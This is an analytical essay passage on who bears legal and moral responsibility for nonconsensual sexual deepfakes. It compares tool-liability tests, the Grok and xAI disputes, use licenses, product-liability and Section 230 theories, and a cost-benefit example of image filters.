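Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act, added in 1998, bans trafficking in tools that break the digital locks on copyrighted works. A tool is illegal if it is "primarily designed or produced" for breaking locks, if it has only limited commercial use otherwise, or if its seller knowingly markets it for that purpose. This test is far stricter than the Betamax rule, under which one substantial lawful use can keep a product legal. In 2000 a federal judge in New York applied section 1201 to DeCSS, a program that unlocked DVDs. The defendants argued that its authors had wanted to play DVDs on computers running Linux, but the judge held that this motive made no difference.

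The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on computer crime, extended the approach to hacking tools. Article 6 requires countries to outlaw making or distributing a device "designed or adapted primarily" for certain computer offenses. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report*, the drafters rejected covering only devices designed exclusively for crime because they feared that prosecutors could almost never prove this. (The British government's "sole purpose" wording for nudification tools takes this narrower approach.) They also rejected covering every device and relying on the owner's intent alone. Their compromise usually excludes dual-use devices, and the prosecution must also prove a direct intent that someone use the device for an offense. Tools made for authorized security testing are exempt.

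Britain went further with the *Police and Justice Act 2006*, which added section 3A to the Computer Misuse Act. The current text, under the heading *Computer misuse offences*, makes it a crime to make or supply an article intending it for a computer offense. It is a separate crime to supply an article "believing that it is likely" to help commit such an offense, whatever it was designed for. The second crime worried security researchers, who use many of the same programs as criminals. Virus Bulletin's *Guidelines issued for UK hacker tool ban* (2008) reports that the government issued guidelines after the industry lobbied it.

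Current guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, the CPS's *Computer Misuse Act*, narrows the offense in practice. Prosecutors should ask whether the developer made the article solely for crime, whether it sells widely through legitimate channels, and whether many people have installed it and use it lawfully. They should also compare its criminal use with its original purpose. A supplier who only suspected misuse is not guilty. The maximum sentence is two years. One of the guidance's sentencing examples includes a section 3A charge against a young man who attacked the websites of Oxford and Cambridge universities. Because he carried out attacks himself, his case is of little use in predicting how a court would treat someone who only supplied a program.

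### Four tools under the tests

These laws use different tests for liability. Inducement, Article 6 and the first British offense require intent, while belief is enough for the second British offense. Section 2512 and Article 6 depend on the main purpose of a design, whereas the Betamax rule depends only on what a product can do. Marketing can prove intent under the inducement rule, and it can itself violate section 2512 or section 1201.

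The actual share of harmful use matters less than one might expect, although the entertainment companies in the Grokster case wanted it to be decisive. The British guidance, which includes the question of whether legitimate use is widespread, comes close to that. Missing safeguards matter least, because none of these laws makes a company liable just for leaving them out, though their absence helped prove Grokster's intent.

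The table applies each test to four tools, replacing the wrong that test was written for, such as illegal copying or hacking, with making nonconsensual sexual deepfakes. The verdicts are estimates and do not describe current law. The add-on is a small file, of the kind Hawkins and colleagues counted, that adapts an open-weight model to one real person.

| Test | What it examines | Open-source face-swapping program | App sold for undressing people | General image editor | Add-on for one person's likeness |
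|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial lawful use (Sony, kept in Cox) | What the product can do | Allowed | Disputed, since consenting adults could use it | Allowed | Allowed if it draws ordinary portraits |
| Inducement (Grokster, kept in Cox) | Intent, shown mainly by marketing | Allowed unless its developers promote abuse | Banned | Allowed unless its maker promotes abuse | Depends on how the uploader presents it |
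| Principal use (proposed in Grokster, not adopted) | Actual share of harmful use | Unknown | Banned | Usually allowed | Unknown |
| "Primarily useful" (section 2512) | Design, and separately advertising | Allowed | Banned | Allowed | Banned only if built or advertised for sexual images |
| "Primarily designed" (section 1201) | Design, other commercial uses, or marketing | Probably allowed | Banned | Allowed | Doubtful, since it may have few commercial uses |
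| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | Main design together with direct intent | Allowed | Banned if prosecutors prove intent | Allowed | Depends on its purpose and the uploader's intent |
| Computer Misuse Act, section 3A | Intent, or belief that a crime is likely | Depends on the supplier's belief | Banned | Probably allowed under the guidance | Depends on the uploader's belief |

The undressing app does badly on almost every test. Its maker's one possible defense is that the Betamax rule considers potential uses, and the app would work on a photo of a consenting adult. A court might answer that this use is not substantial, because none of the sites that Gibson and colleagues studied seriously tried to serve it. In practice, the maker would usually fail the inducement test because of its own advertising. A more careful company with neutral advertisements and a firm consent clause might escape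 both copyright tests, but it would still have trouble with section 2512 or section 1201, which can prohibit a product because of its design alone.

How the face-swapping program is classified depends on whether the test is based on design or use. Cui and colleagues note that such programs, which require considerable expertise, dominated the period when researchers were studying the forum Mr. Deepfakes. Most people using a given program then may have been making pornography without consent, so a test of principal use could ban software that film studios also find useful. The "primarily designed" test could allow too much, because it could ban the original Reddit script, which was written to make pornography, but permit a later program that runs the same algorithm.

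The general editor passes nearly every test when the whole product is judged, but the result can change when a single feature is judged separately. Section 1201 explicitly covers a "component, or part thereof," and a similar law on deepfakes could apply to Grok's "spicy" video mode without applying to the rest of Grok. Inducement would be harder to prove. A plaintiff could point out that Elon Musk posted a picture of himself in a bikini while Grok's new editing feature was spreading, but a joke about his own body does not clearly invite anyone to undress strangers.

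The tests disagree most about the add-on, because its uploader could be almost anyone. A hobbyist might share a file that draws a politician for use in cartoons. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* identified 593 AI services for sexual content on Fiverr, a website where freelancers sell their work, and found that some sellers trained sexually explicit models to order. A seller who does this for a customer's ex-girlfriend would fail nearly every test in the table. But more than half of the sellers aimed their services at OnlyFans, so some customers may be adult performers ordering their own likeness. The files could be technically identical, and only the circumstances of the order would show which one was abusive.

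### A small share of a very large number

None of these tests measures the total harm a product causes, so they favor very large products. Suppose an undressing app makes one million images a month, 95% of them nonconsensual, and a general editor makes one billion, 0.2% of them abusive. The app produces 950,000 abusive images a month, while the editor produces two million, more than twice as many. At these volumes, the editor would match the app if about one in 1,050 of its images were abusive.

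Single-purpose tools have a large audience. The 31 websites that ISD surveyed drew almost 21 million visits in May 2025. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports that the main domain of one leading service received 1.98 million visits that October. Still, a general product can produce images quickly once a popular social network builds it in. Grok made 4.6 million images on X in 11 days, though too many were sexualized for it to serve as an example of a tool with a small share of such images.

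General-purpose models also contribute to abuse that is attributed to other tools. According to Indicator, these models made it possible in 2023 for anyone with one photo to target any woman. If an undressing website runs on an open-weight model, its images should count toward the totals for both the website and the model. Totals also don't measure severity, as the comparison between Grok's images and the videos on Mr. Deepfakes showed.

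Banning the editor would remove 998 million non-abusive images a month, while banning the undressing app would deprive very few people of anything they were entitled to. The editor is therefore not the better candidate for a ban, even though it produces more abusive images in total. The dual-use argument is strongest here as a reason to keep the editor available, but it is a poor reason to leave the editor unchanged. If a better filter cut the abusive share from 0.2% to 0.1%, and the blocked users did not go elsewhere, it would prevent a million abusive images a month, more than the app makes.

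## The argument that the user alone is responsible

If a general image editor stays on the market, somebody is still responsible for the abusive images people make with it. Many developers of deepfake generators think only the user is. *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) examines how such developers reason, through interviews with eleven members of a project that makes face-swapping software.

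### Eleven members of an open-source project

The project is open source, so anyone may read, copy and change its code. Its first leader copied the original Reddit algorithm to GitHub, a website where programmers share their work, and later leaders rewrote it. More than 500 people were often online at once in its chat rooms and forum, where they asked for help and showed off their videos. With the leaders' permission, the researchers recruited eleven volunteers, all men, through the chat server and talked to most of them for about an hour. The volunteers included developers, moderators, hobbyists and people who made deepfakes for a living.

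The researchers chose this project because its developers had taken a public stand on ethics, which few others had done. The interviews therefore show how relatively conscientious developers defend their work, but they are poor evidence about projects whose developers welcome abuse, such as a rival whose GitHub page linked to a pornographic website.

Much of the members' reasoning started from Freedom 0, the free-software movement's term for the right to run a program for any purpose. The project's license, the GNU General Public License, guarantees this right. One leader said that people were free to use the software and "we can't do anything about that." Widder and colleagues point out that this leader had helped to choose the license. By the time of the interviews, changing it was practically impossible because many past contributors, some of them anonymous, would have had to consent.

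The leaders had discussed adding a filter against pornography, or a watermark identifying videos as fake. Many members saw no point, since anyone can delete a filter from open code. One leader thought a filter would make things worse, because users would copy the code into a new project with no filter, moderators, or rules.

Several members also thought that deepfakes would spread whatever the project did. One leader made this argument about an election that somebody had probably tried to influence with the project's software, saying that the person could easily have found another program. If he was right, the project made little difference to the outcome. But that does not by itself excuse the project, just as a getaway driver is not innocent because the robbers could have hired somebody else.

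Another contributor said that blaming the project would be like blaming the people who make paint and canvas. Others compared the software to Photoshop. One of them admitted that face swapping was more powerful and could do more harm, but he still wanted to leave its use to each person's conscience.

Some members went further and argued that more deepfakes would protect the public. People who had seen plenty of fakes would stop believing every video, much as they had learned to doubt photographs after Photoshop. This might help against political hoaxes and some kinds of fraud, but it does very little for the victims of sexual deepfakes, who can suffer even when every viewer knows the picture is fake.

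The members did try to discourage abuse. They stated publicly that the software was for ethical uses only, and the leaders banned people who asked for help with pornography, even consensual pornography, because they had no practical way to check consent. One leader considered refusing to help the best form of control they had. They were also protecting themselves. After Google removed the project from its search results and GitHub hid it behind a login page, the leaders cleaned up old discussions and adopted a code of conduct, partly to get the login page lifted.

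Their efforts had limits. One leader sometimes learned from crash reports that people were using the program to make pornography. He tried not to look at those details, but he used the reports to fix the software, which presumably helped those people finish their videos.

The members disagreed about what makes a sexual deepfake wrong. Some thought it acceptable to make one of a person without her consent as long as nobody else saw it, while others considered consent essential. They also disagreed about whether the software should be easy to use. One developer wanted to open a difficult field to everybody, but a minor contributor believed the project was deliberately keeping the program hard to use to deter people with bad intentions. Another member said that people who want to make abusive pornography "just want the end result," and thought that built-in restrictions would stop many of them,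 though not the best programmers. His remark is hard to reconcile with the comparison to paint, because if a change in the design would stop many abusers, the designers have some influence over how much abuse there is.

Widder and colleagues explain that openness did not solve this problem because it helps with harms that come from faulty code, but not with harms that come from using a program that works as designed. Outsiders can find faults in open code by reading it. One member recalled a closed face-swapping app whose author had hidden software in it that mined cryptocurrency on users' computers. But reading the code does not reveal what a user in another country is doing with the program.

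### X's statement and xAI's lawsuit

Large companies with far more control over their users have made the same argument. On January 3, 2026, during the Grok scandal, X's safety team announced that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* noted that the statement offered no apology for how Grok worked. A legal scholar wrote in the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) that it was unclear whether X had acted against any users.

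The comparison with uploading is fair to the user, who wants the same image in either case and is just as guilty, but it describes the company's part less fairly. When a user uploads an illegal picture, X only stores and displays it, whereas Grok generates the picture from an ordinary photo and a sentence of text. As Bouchaud notes, the output depends on the model's parameters as well as on the prompt, and users do not set those parameters.

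Within two weeks, X had gone beyond punishing users and restricted Grok's account. However, Matthews (2026) reported that the new limits applied only where such images were illegal, and that journalists could still get around them. Ofcom's investigation of X was still open in October (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026).

On July 14, xAI sued a Grok user, a South Carolina man whom police had arrested in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. Brittain (2026), in *Musk’s xAI sues Grok user over sexualized ‘deepfakes’*, reports that xAI, which filed the suit in a federal court in Texas, accused him of breaking its terms of service by making child sexual abuse material with Grok. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, points out that plaintiffs in other suits were arguing at the same time that xAI was responsible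 for what Grok made.

Besides damages for breach of contract, xAI asked the court to make the man pay for the lawsuits that his victims had brought against the company, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026). xAI's terms include an indemnity clause, in which the user promises to cover the company's losses. Techdirt objected that xAI was suing the man for using the tool in a way that the company had made possible.

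An indemnity clause decides who pays in the end, so it does not support the view that the user alone is responsible. The company needs the clause most when a court might hold the company itself liable to the victims. The clause may also be worth very little in practice, because hardly any user could repay a noticeable part of the company's possible losses. The Minnesota Attorney General notes that SpaceX, xAI's parent company, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from these and other claims.

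### Whether a tool can be neutral

The comparison with paint depends on an old claim in the philosophy of technology, that tools are neutral and only their uses are good or bad. Joseph Pitt defends this claim in "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill" (2014). He argues that only people have values. Somebody who took a device apart or studied its blueprints would find parts and measurements but no values. Many people with different aims also contribute to any complicated product, so it is unclear whose values it would contain.

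The claim that a deepfake generator is neutral is a good reason not to blame the software, but it does not clear the developers, because they have values and made choices when they wrote it.

Boaz Miller rejects the neutrality claim itself in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021). Miller argues that we can discover values in a device by examining its physical properties, and that these values matter because devices go on affecting people long after their designers have moved on. Anyone who tested DeepNude, for example, could have discovered that it only worked on images of women, without asking the programmer what he intended. A program that swaps any face onto any other shows no such bias, so Miller's argument has less force against the project that Widder and colleagues studied.

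David Morrow's objection, published in *Science and Engineering Ethics* in 2014, applies to both. Morrow takes the neutrality claim to mean that a technology can do harm on balance only if its users have bad desires. He replies that a technology changes how easy an action is, and that this can lead even decent people to do harm together. Suppose thousands of people post deepfakes as harmless satire. The public may come to distrust real recordings, even though none of the posters wants that. One of the eleven members worried about this future, in which nobody could trust video evidence. It is also a problem for those who hoped that more fakes would protect people.

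Morrow also suggests extending the argument to people with mixed motives, who have a bad desire and some reluctance to act on it. Many teenagers who misuse nudification apps are probably like this. A boy who is curious about a classmate and uneasy about it might never have spent days collecting hundreds of photos and training a model. An app that needs one photo and 30 seconds gives him much less time to reconsider. He is still to blame if he goes ahead, but the people who removed the effort helped determine whether he would.

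Another weakness of the paint comparison is that paint supplies no skill. A person who wants a realistic nude of his neighbor has to be able to paint one or find somebody who can. If he hires a painter who knows that the neighbor has not agreed, most people would blame them both. A service like Grok does the painter's work, but software cannot be blamed, so the painter's share of responsibility most plausibly falls on the company that operates the service and decides which requests it accepts. Traditional Photoshop falls between paint and Grok because the user still does most of the skilled work by hand. The face-swapping project was closer to Photoshop than to Grok, since its users had to gather material, set up the software and learn to get good results.

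### The free act of another person

A defender of the toolmaker can accept all this and still argue that the user's decision separates the maker from the harm. The classic statement is *Causation in the Law* (1959), by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. In one of their examples, a man throws away a lit cigarette and sets fire to some bracken. As the flames are dying, a second man deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré say that the second man caused the forest fire and the first did not. In general, a later act breaks the causal chain if it is free, deliberate and done with knowledge of the circumstances.

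The classmate who used the website to make a fake nude image of Nora fits this description, and the developer of the open-weight model behind the site had finished its work long before. If Hart and Honoré are right, it would be strange to say that the developer caused her injury, even though the injury might not have happened without the model.

But Hart and Honoré recognized that a person may be responsible for a harm without causing it, by giving somebody else the opportunity to do it. In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house left the front door unlocked when he went out to buy wallpaper, and a thief walked in and stole jewelry. Although the thief acted freely, the court made the decorator pay, because he should have locked the door precisely to prevent theft.

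This reasoning applies to a toolmaker only if the toolmaker had a similar duty. The decorator was looking after the house at the owner's request, but an unpaid programmer has no such relationship with Nora and has promised her nothing. Predictable misuse does not create a duty by itself, or every seller of kitchen knives would have one, but it does remove the excuse that the misuse was a surprise. This excuse gets weaker as a product grows, because a company that handles millions of requests can be nearly certain that some are abusive, even though it cannot predict which user will make the next one.

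The argument also assumes that the toolmaker acts first and the user last. That is true of downloaded software but not of Grok, which xAI is still running when the harm occurs. The user chooses freely and deliberately but, unlike the second man, who took over the fire, does not take over something that xAI has left behind.

Hart and Honoré's principle does not apply to a child too young to grasp what he is doing. A 15-year-old usually knows that he is humiliating a classmate, but an 11-year-old who has seen an advertisement for a funny app may not. The younger child's act is a poor reason to excuse the adults who sold him the app.

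### Finding and punishing users

Blaming the user, even if justified, would do little for victims if nobody could identify him. On March 26, 2026, Sandi Johnson of RAINN told a Minnesota House committee that more than half of victims do not know who the perpetrator is, and that this makes criminal laws against those who spread the images ineffective. The Minnesota Attorney General later repeated the figure in court, citing only this testimony.

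The written testimony, filed with RAINN's leaflet *Protect Victims*, gives no source for the figure. Neither the leaflet nor RAINN's *Get the Facts About Tech-Enabled Sexual Abuse* (2025) contains it. Johnson had just been speaking of victims of "tech enabled sexual abuse," which RAINN defines to include hacking, cyberstalking and catfishing. Even if the figure is accurate for that whole group, it may be wrong for people who appear in deepfakes.

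Studies of related abuse differ on who commits it. *Prevalence and Impact of Revenge Pornography on a Sample of Portuguese Women* cites a study in which the perpetrator had a personal relationship with the victim in 86% of cases. In a Swedish survey of people aged 16 to 29, *Sexual violence across gender identities and sexual orientations*, young women whose sexual pictures had been shared without consent were more likely than young men to name a partner or acquaintance as the perpetrator, and young men more often named a stranger. Neither result transfers easily to deepfakes, because a real nude photo usually starts out with someone the victim trusted, whereas a stranger can make a fake one from any public picture. Flynn et al. (2025), in *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, found very little research on the perpetrators of deepfake abuse.

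Police can often trace an account, so a victim who cannot name the perpetrator may still get help. But a victim who does know the perpetrator may have no crime to report. According to RAINN's leaflet, Minnesota punished people for spreading sexual deepfakes but not for making them, so a woman could know who had made one and be unable to report a crime. A legislature can close that gap without regulating the software.

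The best available numbers on enforcement come from xAI's own complaint, which Techdirt quotes. In 2026 the company had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for reports of child sexual abuse material. These had led to at least 244 arrests, or about one for every 300 reports. The true rate is probably higher, because several reports may concern one person, investigations take months, and police do not always tell a company what came of its report. But police give child abuse a higher priority than almost any other online crime, so reports of fake nudes of adults are unlikely to lead to arrests more often.

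The number of offenders is also large. PsyPost's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* describes a survey in which 3.2% of participants admitted to making, sharing or threatening to share sexual deepfakes. The share was 6.1% in the United Kingdom and 2.6% in the United States. Even if the true American figure were a tenth of that, hundreds of thousands of adults would be offenders, far more than prosecutors could charge. Punishing a few might deter others, but people who see the images as a joke may not expect punishment.

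Tracing users often requires help from the company that runs the generator. Techdirt quotes from a lawsuit against xAI over a man who allegedly used Grok to make more than 7,000 abusive images from one photo of his 11-year-old stepdaughter. The suit says xAI reported him but sent only the original photo. When police asked for the generated images and IP addresses that would have identified him quickly, the company allegedly did not reply. If so, xAI made it harder to find a user while telling the public that users would face the consequences. When someone runs an open-weight model on a home computer, there may be no company records to ask for.

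Civil suits have similar limits. The DEFIANCE Act, a bill that would let victims sue, passed the US Senate unanimously in January 2026 and went to the House, according to SVPA, a campaign group that helped write it. A victim would still need to know whom to sue, and a student or a fraudster abroad may have no money that a court can reach.

The view that the user alone is responsible is hardest to defend when the user is a child. In *Youth-Produced Images Are the Majority of Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, Finkelhor, Colburn and colleagues (2026) asked people aged 18 to 28 about image abuse in their childhood. The respondents described 3,254 episodes, and young people were the perpetrators in 30% of them. The study covers all kinds of sexual images, and the share may be higher for deepfakes, which need no access to a private photo. Under Minnesota's criminal code, a child under 14 cannot commit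 a crime. The 12-year-old in Molly Kelly's testimony, who makes a deepfake between classes, could therefore seriously harm a classmate without being criminally responsible. Schools and parents should respond, but most people would not want to leave the matter entirely to them when an adult has made money from the app.

### Licenses that forbid harmful uses

Some researchers answer that programmers who feel their license leaves them powerless can write a different one. Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2022) propose in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* that developers share their models openly on the condition that users avoid certain harmful uses. Stability AI released the image model Stable Diffusion under such a license in 2022.

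The model's owner could sue a user who breaks the license for breach of contract or for infringing the owner's intellectual property. Contractor and colleagues acknowledge that the owner must be prepared to detect violations and take legal action. Legal action could work against a company that builds a nudification website on a restricted model, if the owner can tell which model the website uses, but it is nearly useless against a classmate who downloads the model at home. Nora could not normally enforce the license because she is not a party to it. Many of the add-ons for depicting real people that Hawkins and colleagues counted were built on Stable Diffusion, so the license evidently did not stop people from making them.

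Another problem is that a developer who releases software under an ordinary open-source license cannot withdraw the permission later, as Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses*. Microsoft published the language model WizardLM 2 under one of these licenses, then deleted it because nobody had tested it for toxic output. By then other people had copied it and were sharing it lawfully. Gagnon and colleagues propose licenses that let the developer add restrictions or revoke permission after release, as long as the change applies to everybody and serves to prevent harm or legal liability. They concede that the new terms probably would not reach every user.

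The free software movement rejects all such restrictions. Its founder, Richard Stallman, argues in *Why Programs Must Not Limit the Freedom to Run Them* that a developer should have no more power over what people do with a program than a pen maker has over what they write. He also thinks the restrictions would fail, because a government that tortures people will not obey a software license. He adds that ordinary users would have to study a different list of forbidden activities for every program on their computers.

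These objections are reasonable, and the weak enforcement of existing licenses supports the second one. But they concern what a license may forbid, which is a narrower question than what a developer should build. A program can come with a filter against sexual images switched on by default and still respect Freedom 0, because the license lets anyone remove the filter. The leaders of the face-swapping project were right that skilled users would remove it, but according to their own colleague, many less skilled users would not.

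## The argument that the toolmaker is responsible

If a built-in filter would stop many unskilled users, whoever decides whether to include it has some control over the abuse. *Deepfake Liability* (Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky, 2026) bases a legal theory on that control. It proposes that victims of sexual deepfakes sue the companies behind the generators for selling a product with a dangerous design, much as an injured driver sues a carmaker.

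### Why the maker

The three scholars reach this proposal partly by ruling out alternatives. Users are often anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. Social networks would be better targets, but a US law, Section 230, shields online services from liability for content supplied by others. New legislation is slow. An American built a gas-powered car in the early 1890s, but the first state law requiring passengers to wear seat belts did not take effect until 1984. But judges developed modern product liability themselves in the 1960s and 1970s and can extend it without waiting for a legislature.

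The comparison with seat belts now looks too pessimistic, at least at the state level. Minnesota's ban on nudification tools took effect on August 1, 2026, and xAI failed to block it, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026).

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues also argue that the makers should be responsible because they supply the capability that turned a rare abuse into a common one, and they keep the profits while victims suffer the harm. The makers can also affect every user with one design change, whereas a lawsuit against a user affects only that person.

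The proposal covers companies that develop or deploy image and video generators, and the article names OpenAI, Google, Stability AI, NVIDIA and Adobe as market leaders. The article complains that makers build in no safety measures, but it also reports that Google kept its early image models from the public because it worried about misuse, that Google forbids sexually explicit output, and that OpenAI delayed its video generator Sora over similar worries. The article hardly mentions nudification websites, whose design is much harder to defend. The theory is probably strongest against a large company that leaves out a safeguard its rivals include, because the rivals' products show that the safeguard is feasible.

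### A defect in the design

American law recognizes three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect is a mistake in making a particular item, such as a car with a badly fitted brake. A warning defect is a failure to tell buyers about a danger. A design defect is present in every copy, because the product is dangerous even when it works as planned. Grok's edits of women's photos best fit the description of a design defect, since nothing in the software had broken.

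Courts usually identify design defects with a risk-utility test, under which a product is defective if it lacks a safety measure that would have been worth its cost. To apply the test to software, a court must first accept that software is a product. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, defines a product as "tangible personal property," which software is not. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues point to recent decisions that nonetheless treated software as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida did so for a chatbot app, so far as the claims concerned defects in the app. A Florida state court had done the same for Lyft's ride-hailing app. These decisions come from trial courts, so judges elsewhere are free to disagree. The European Union settled the question in 2024 with a directive that covers software.

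The article then describes a safe generator as one that nobody could use to "anonymously, immediately, and untraceably create deepfakes of real people" in sexual contexts. Two safeguards would achieve this. First, the company would register its users and embed a hidden mark in each image that could be traced to whoever made it. Synthesia, a company that makes videos with AI presenters, began marking its videos this way after people used its service for misinformation, and it keeps a record of every video. Second, the generator would block sexual images of identifiable people, for example by drawing a nude from a written description but refusing to start from an uploaded photo. This would protect Nora better than it would protect a film star, because a model that has learned a famous face may draw it from a name alone.

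The article is inconsistent about whether a company needs both safeguards. At one point it says that sexual output should be traceable, or should not show an identifiable person, "or possibly both." If traceability were enough, a website that kept good records of its customers could keep making fake nudes of women. Nora could find out who had made the picture, but only after learning that it existed. If sexual images of identifiable people are also banned, nudification tools have no lawful design, except perhaps one that verifies consent.

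The proposal is milder than it first sounds, because companies would be liable only for careless design. A company that adopted the required safeguards would owe nothing, even if an abusive image got through.

A victim must also show that the company owed her a duty of care. Courts once limited this duty to people who had bought the product, but most now extend it to any foreseeable victim, including bystanders. The test is whether the company could foresee this kind of harm to this kind of person. Makers often reply that nobody can foresee everything people will do with a general tool, which is true, but the law doesn't require them to. A programmer in early 2017 might have been honestly surprised by face-swapped pornography, but no company selling photo-editing software in 2026 can be. The reply would still protect a maker from liability to the first victims of a really new form of misuse.

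Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues answer the objection that the user's own act caused the harm by imagining someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground. If a child picks it up and shoots another child, the person who left it is liable. The comparison works well for a 12-year-old with a nudification app but is less convincing for an adult who knows what he is doing. For adults, the better precedent is the case of the decorator who left the front door unlocked, though a victim would have to persuade a court that the app's maker had a duty like the decorator's.

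The three scholars also use the playground example to suggest that the child who fired the gun may be traumatized and could have a claim too. Similarly, a young user might sue the company that gave him a generator without safeguards. Many victims would find this offensive, but it follows from the view that adults should not hand children dangerous things.

Victims may also struggle to recover money. In product cases, courts usually compensate emotional harm only when it results from a physical injury, and deepfakes rarely injure anyone physically. The article responds that this rule exists to prevent an unlimited number of claims, whereas a fake nude singles out one person. A judge could accept that argument, but doing so would extend the law. A victim might instead ask for the company's gains, which the article suggests calculating as either the money the company saved by leaving out safeguards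 or all its profits from the unsafe product. For a general-purpose editor with millions of innocent customers, total profits would be far out of proportion to the harm.

The theory works less well for other deepfakes. The article concedes that nobody in particular suffers "harm to democracy" from a political fake, so perhaps no one is entitled to sue for it. A business that loses money to a cloned voice has a clear loss, but American courts are often reluctant to award damages for careless conduct that causes only financial harm.

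### Section 230 and images that a company makes

Under Section 230, nobody may treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider." Anyone responsible, "in whole or in part," for creating or developing the information counts as an information content provider, so a company can lose the protection by helping to create the content.

When someone uploads a fake nude to X, Section 230 gives X immunity because the user provided the image. But when Grok makes the picture, xAI's own model generates the entire fake body. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues conclude that makers have no immunity, though they say much more about why social networks do. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar in a non-binding remark during oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, saying that AI can generate content that goes beyond selecting or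 analyzing other people's.

A company could answer that it supplied a neutral tool and the user supplied the idea. The best-known test comes from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), in which a federal appeals court held that a website loses its immunity if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. A website does this if its form requires users to state an illegal preference, but not if a user types one into a blank comment box. A generator falls somewhere between the two. The blameworthy idea of undressing a particular woman comes from the user, but the wrong lies in the realistic sexual picture of her, which the user could not have made by typing alone. The generator therefore seems to contribute materially, though a court could reasonably give more weight to the user's request.

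Plaintiffs can also get around the shield by suing over the product itself rather than what it published. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the same appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed, after their sons died in a high-speed crash. The court held that the duty to design a safe product is different from a publisher's duties. The Verge describes writer and influencer Ashley St. Clair's suit against xAI as making this type of argument.

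Liability is less clear for a company that releases an open-weight model and never sees the pictures. A footnote in *Deepfake Liability* lists Section 230 and the First Amendment as probable obstacles to claims against such a company. The company could argue that other people provided every image. A victim could answer that she is suing it for releasing a dangerous model, not for publishing anything.

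### Knowingly supplying the means of a wrong

The legal theory rests on a simpler moral idea, that a person who knowingly supplies the means of a wrong shares the blame. In the English case *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1958), the judge Patrick Devlin imagined a man who sells a gun to somebody he knows will use it for murder. Devlin thought the seller could be guilty of helping even if he wanted only his profit and did not care whether the victim lived. The owner of an undressing website is in much the same position. He may bear no ill will toward the women in the photos, but he knows what his product is for.

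The maker of general-purpose editing software knows only that some of its customers will abuse the product. Carmakers know that some of their customers will drive drunk, and few people call them accomplices. This statistical knowledge seems too weak to make selling the product wrong, but it does support a smaller duty to take reasonable precautions, which people also expect of carmakers.

The company behind a closed generator can check requests for misuse before any harm happens, because each one reaches its servers in plain language. A carmaker has no similar chance to check what a driver plans to do. The company can't excuse itself by saying that no employee reads the requests, because it decided whether its software would check them, just as a gun dealer who wore earplugs to avoid hearing his customers' plans would not be innocent.

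Over time, a toolmaker also learns more about how its tool is misused. When users first asked Grok to put women in bikinis, xAI might have thought these were just a few odd requests. By the first week of January 2026, the pictures were public and Grok's own account had posted about failed safeguards, so each further day without restrictions was harder to excuse.

If blame depended on what a developer knew, one that tested its model for abuse and recorded the results would be worse off than one that never checked, which would give companies a reason not to test. The argument therefore works better if blame depends on what a maker should have known.

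### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Economists of law reach a similar conclusion without asking who deserves blame. Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should reduce the total cost of accidents, including the cost of preventing them. One way is to make the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, the "cheapest cost avoider," pay for it. That party will then take precautions whenever they cost less than the damages. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues cite the legal scholar Catherine Sharkey, who thinks AI developers are usually the cheapest cost avoiders because they know most about their products' faults.

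Taken literally, this seems wrong, because the abuser can prevent the harm simply by leaving the photo alone. But the threat of paying damages deters only people who expect to be caught and have money to lose, so it won't deter a 15-year-old with neither worry. Nora could have prevented the picture by never posting a photo, but if every possible victim had to do the same, the total loss would be enormous. A company has money, expects to be sued and can make one change for everybody.

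An invented example illustrates the calculation. Suppose an image editor has a million users, and 0.1% of them, or 1,000 people, each make one abusive image. If each image does $20,000 of harm, the total is $20 million. A filter costing $3 million that stops 60% of the abuse would prevent $12 million of harm, for a net gain of $9 million. If the filter also wrongly refused legitimate requests worth $10 million to the people who made them, the result would be a net loss of $1 million.

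| Cost, in millions of dollars | No filter | Filter with no mistakes | Filter that also refuses legitimate requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to victims | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| Filter | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Lost legitimate use | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 20 | 11 | 21 |

The filter in the last column costs $1 million more than it saves. In this example, it would be worthwhile only if the wrongful refusals cost less than $9 million.

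Liability can push a company into installing such a filter even though it costs more overall than it saves. If the company must pay for abuse, the filter saves it $12 million in damages. The refused customers lose $10 million, but perhaps only $1 million of that would have reached the company as revenue. Adding the $3 million cost of the filter itself, the company gives up $4 million to save $12 million. Nobody sues the company when its image generator refuses to draw a breast for a medical leaflet, so wrongful refusals cost it little and may go unnoticed. This is the best economic objection to making toolmakers pay. Courts should therefore count wrongful refusals when they decide which safeguards a maker owed.

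The size of the problem depends on what the filter blocks. A filter that blocked all nudity would hinder painters, medical teachers and adult performers. Blocking only sexualized edits of uploaded photos of real people would cause a far smaller loss, because few people have a legitimate need to make them. The $10 million loss is plausible for the broad filter but not for the narrow one.

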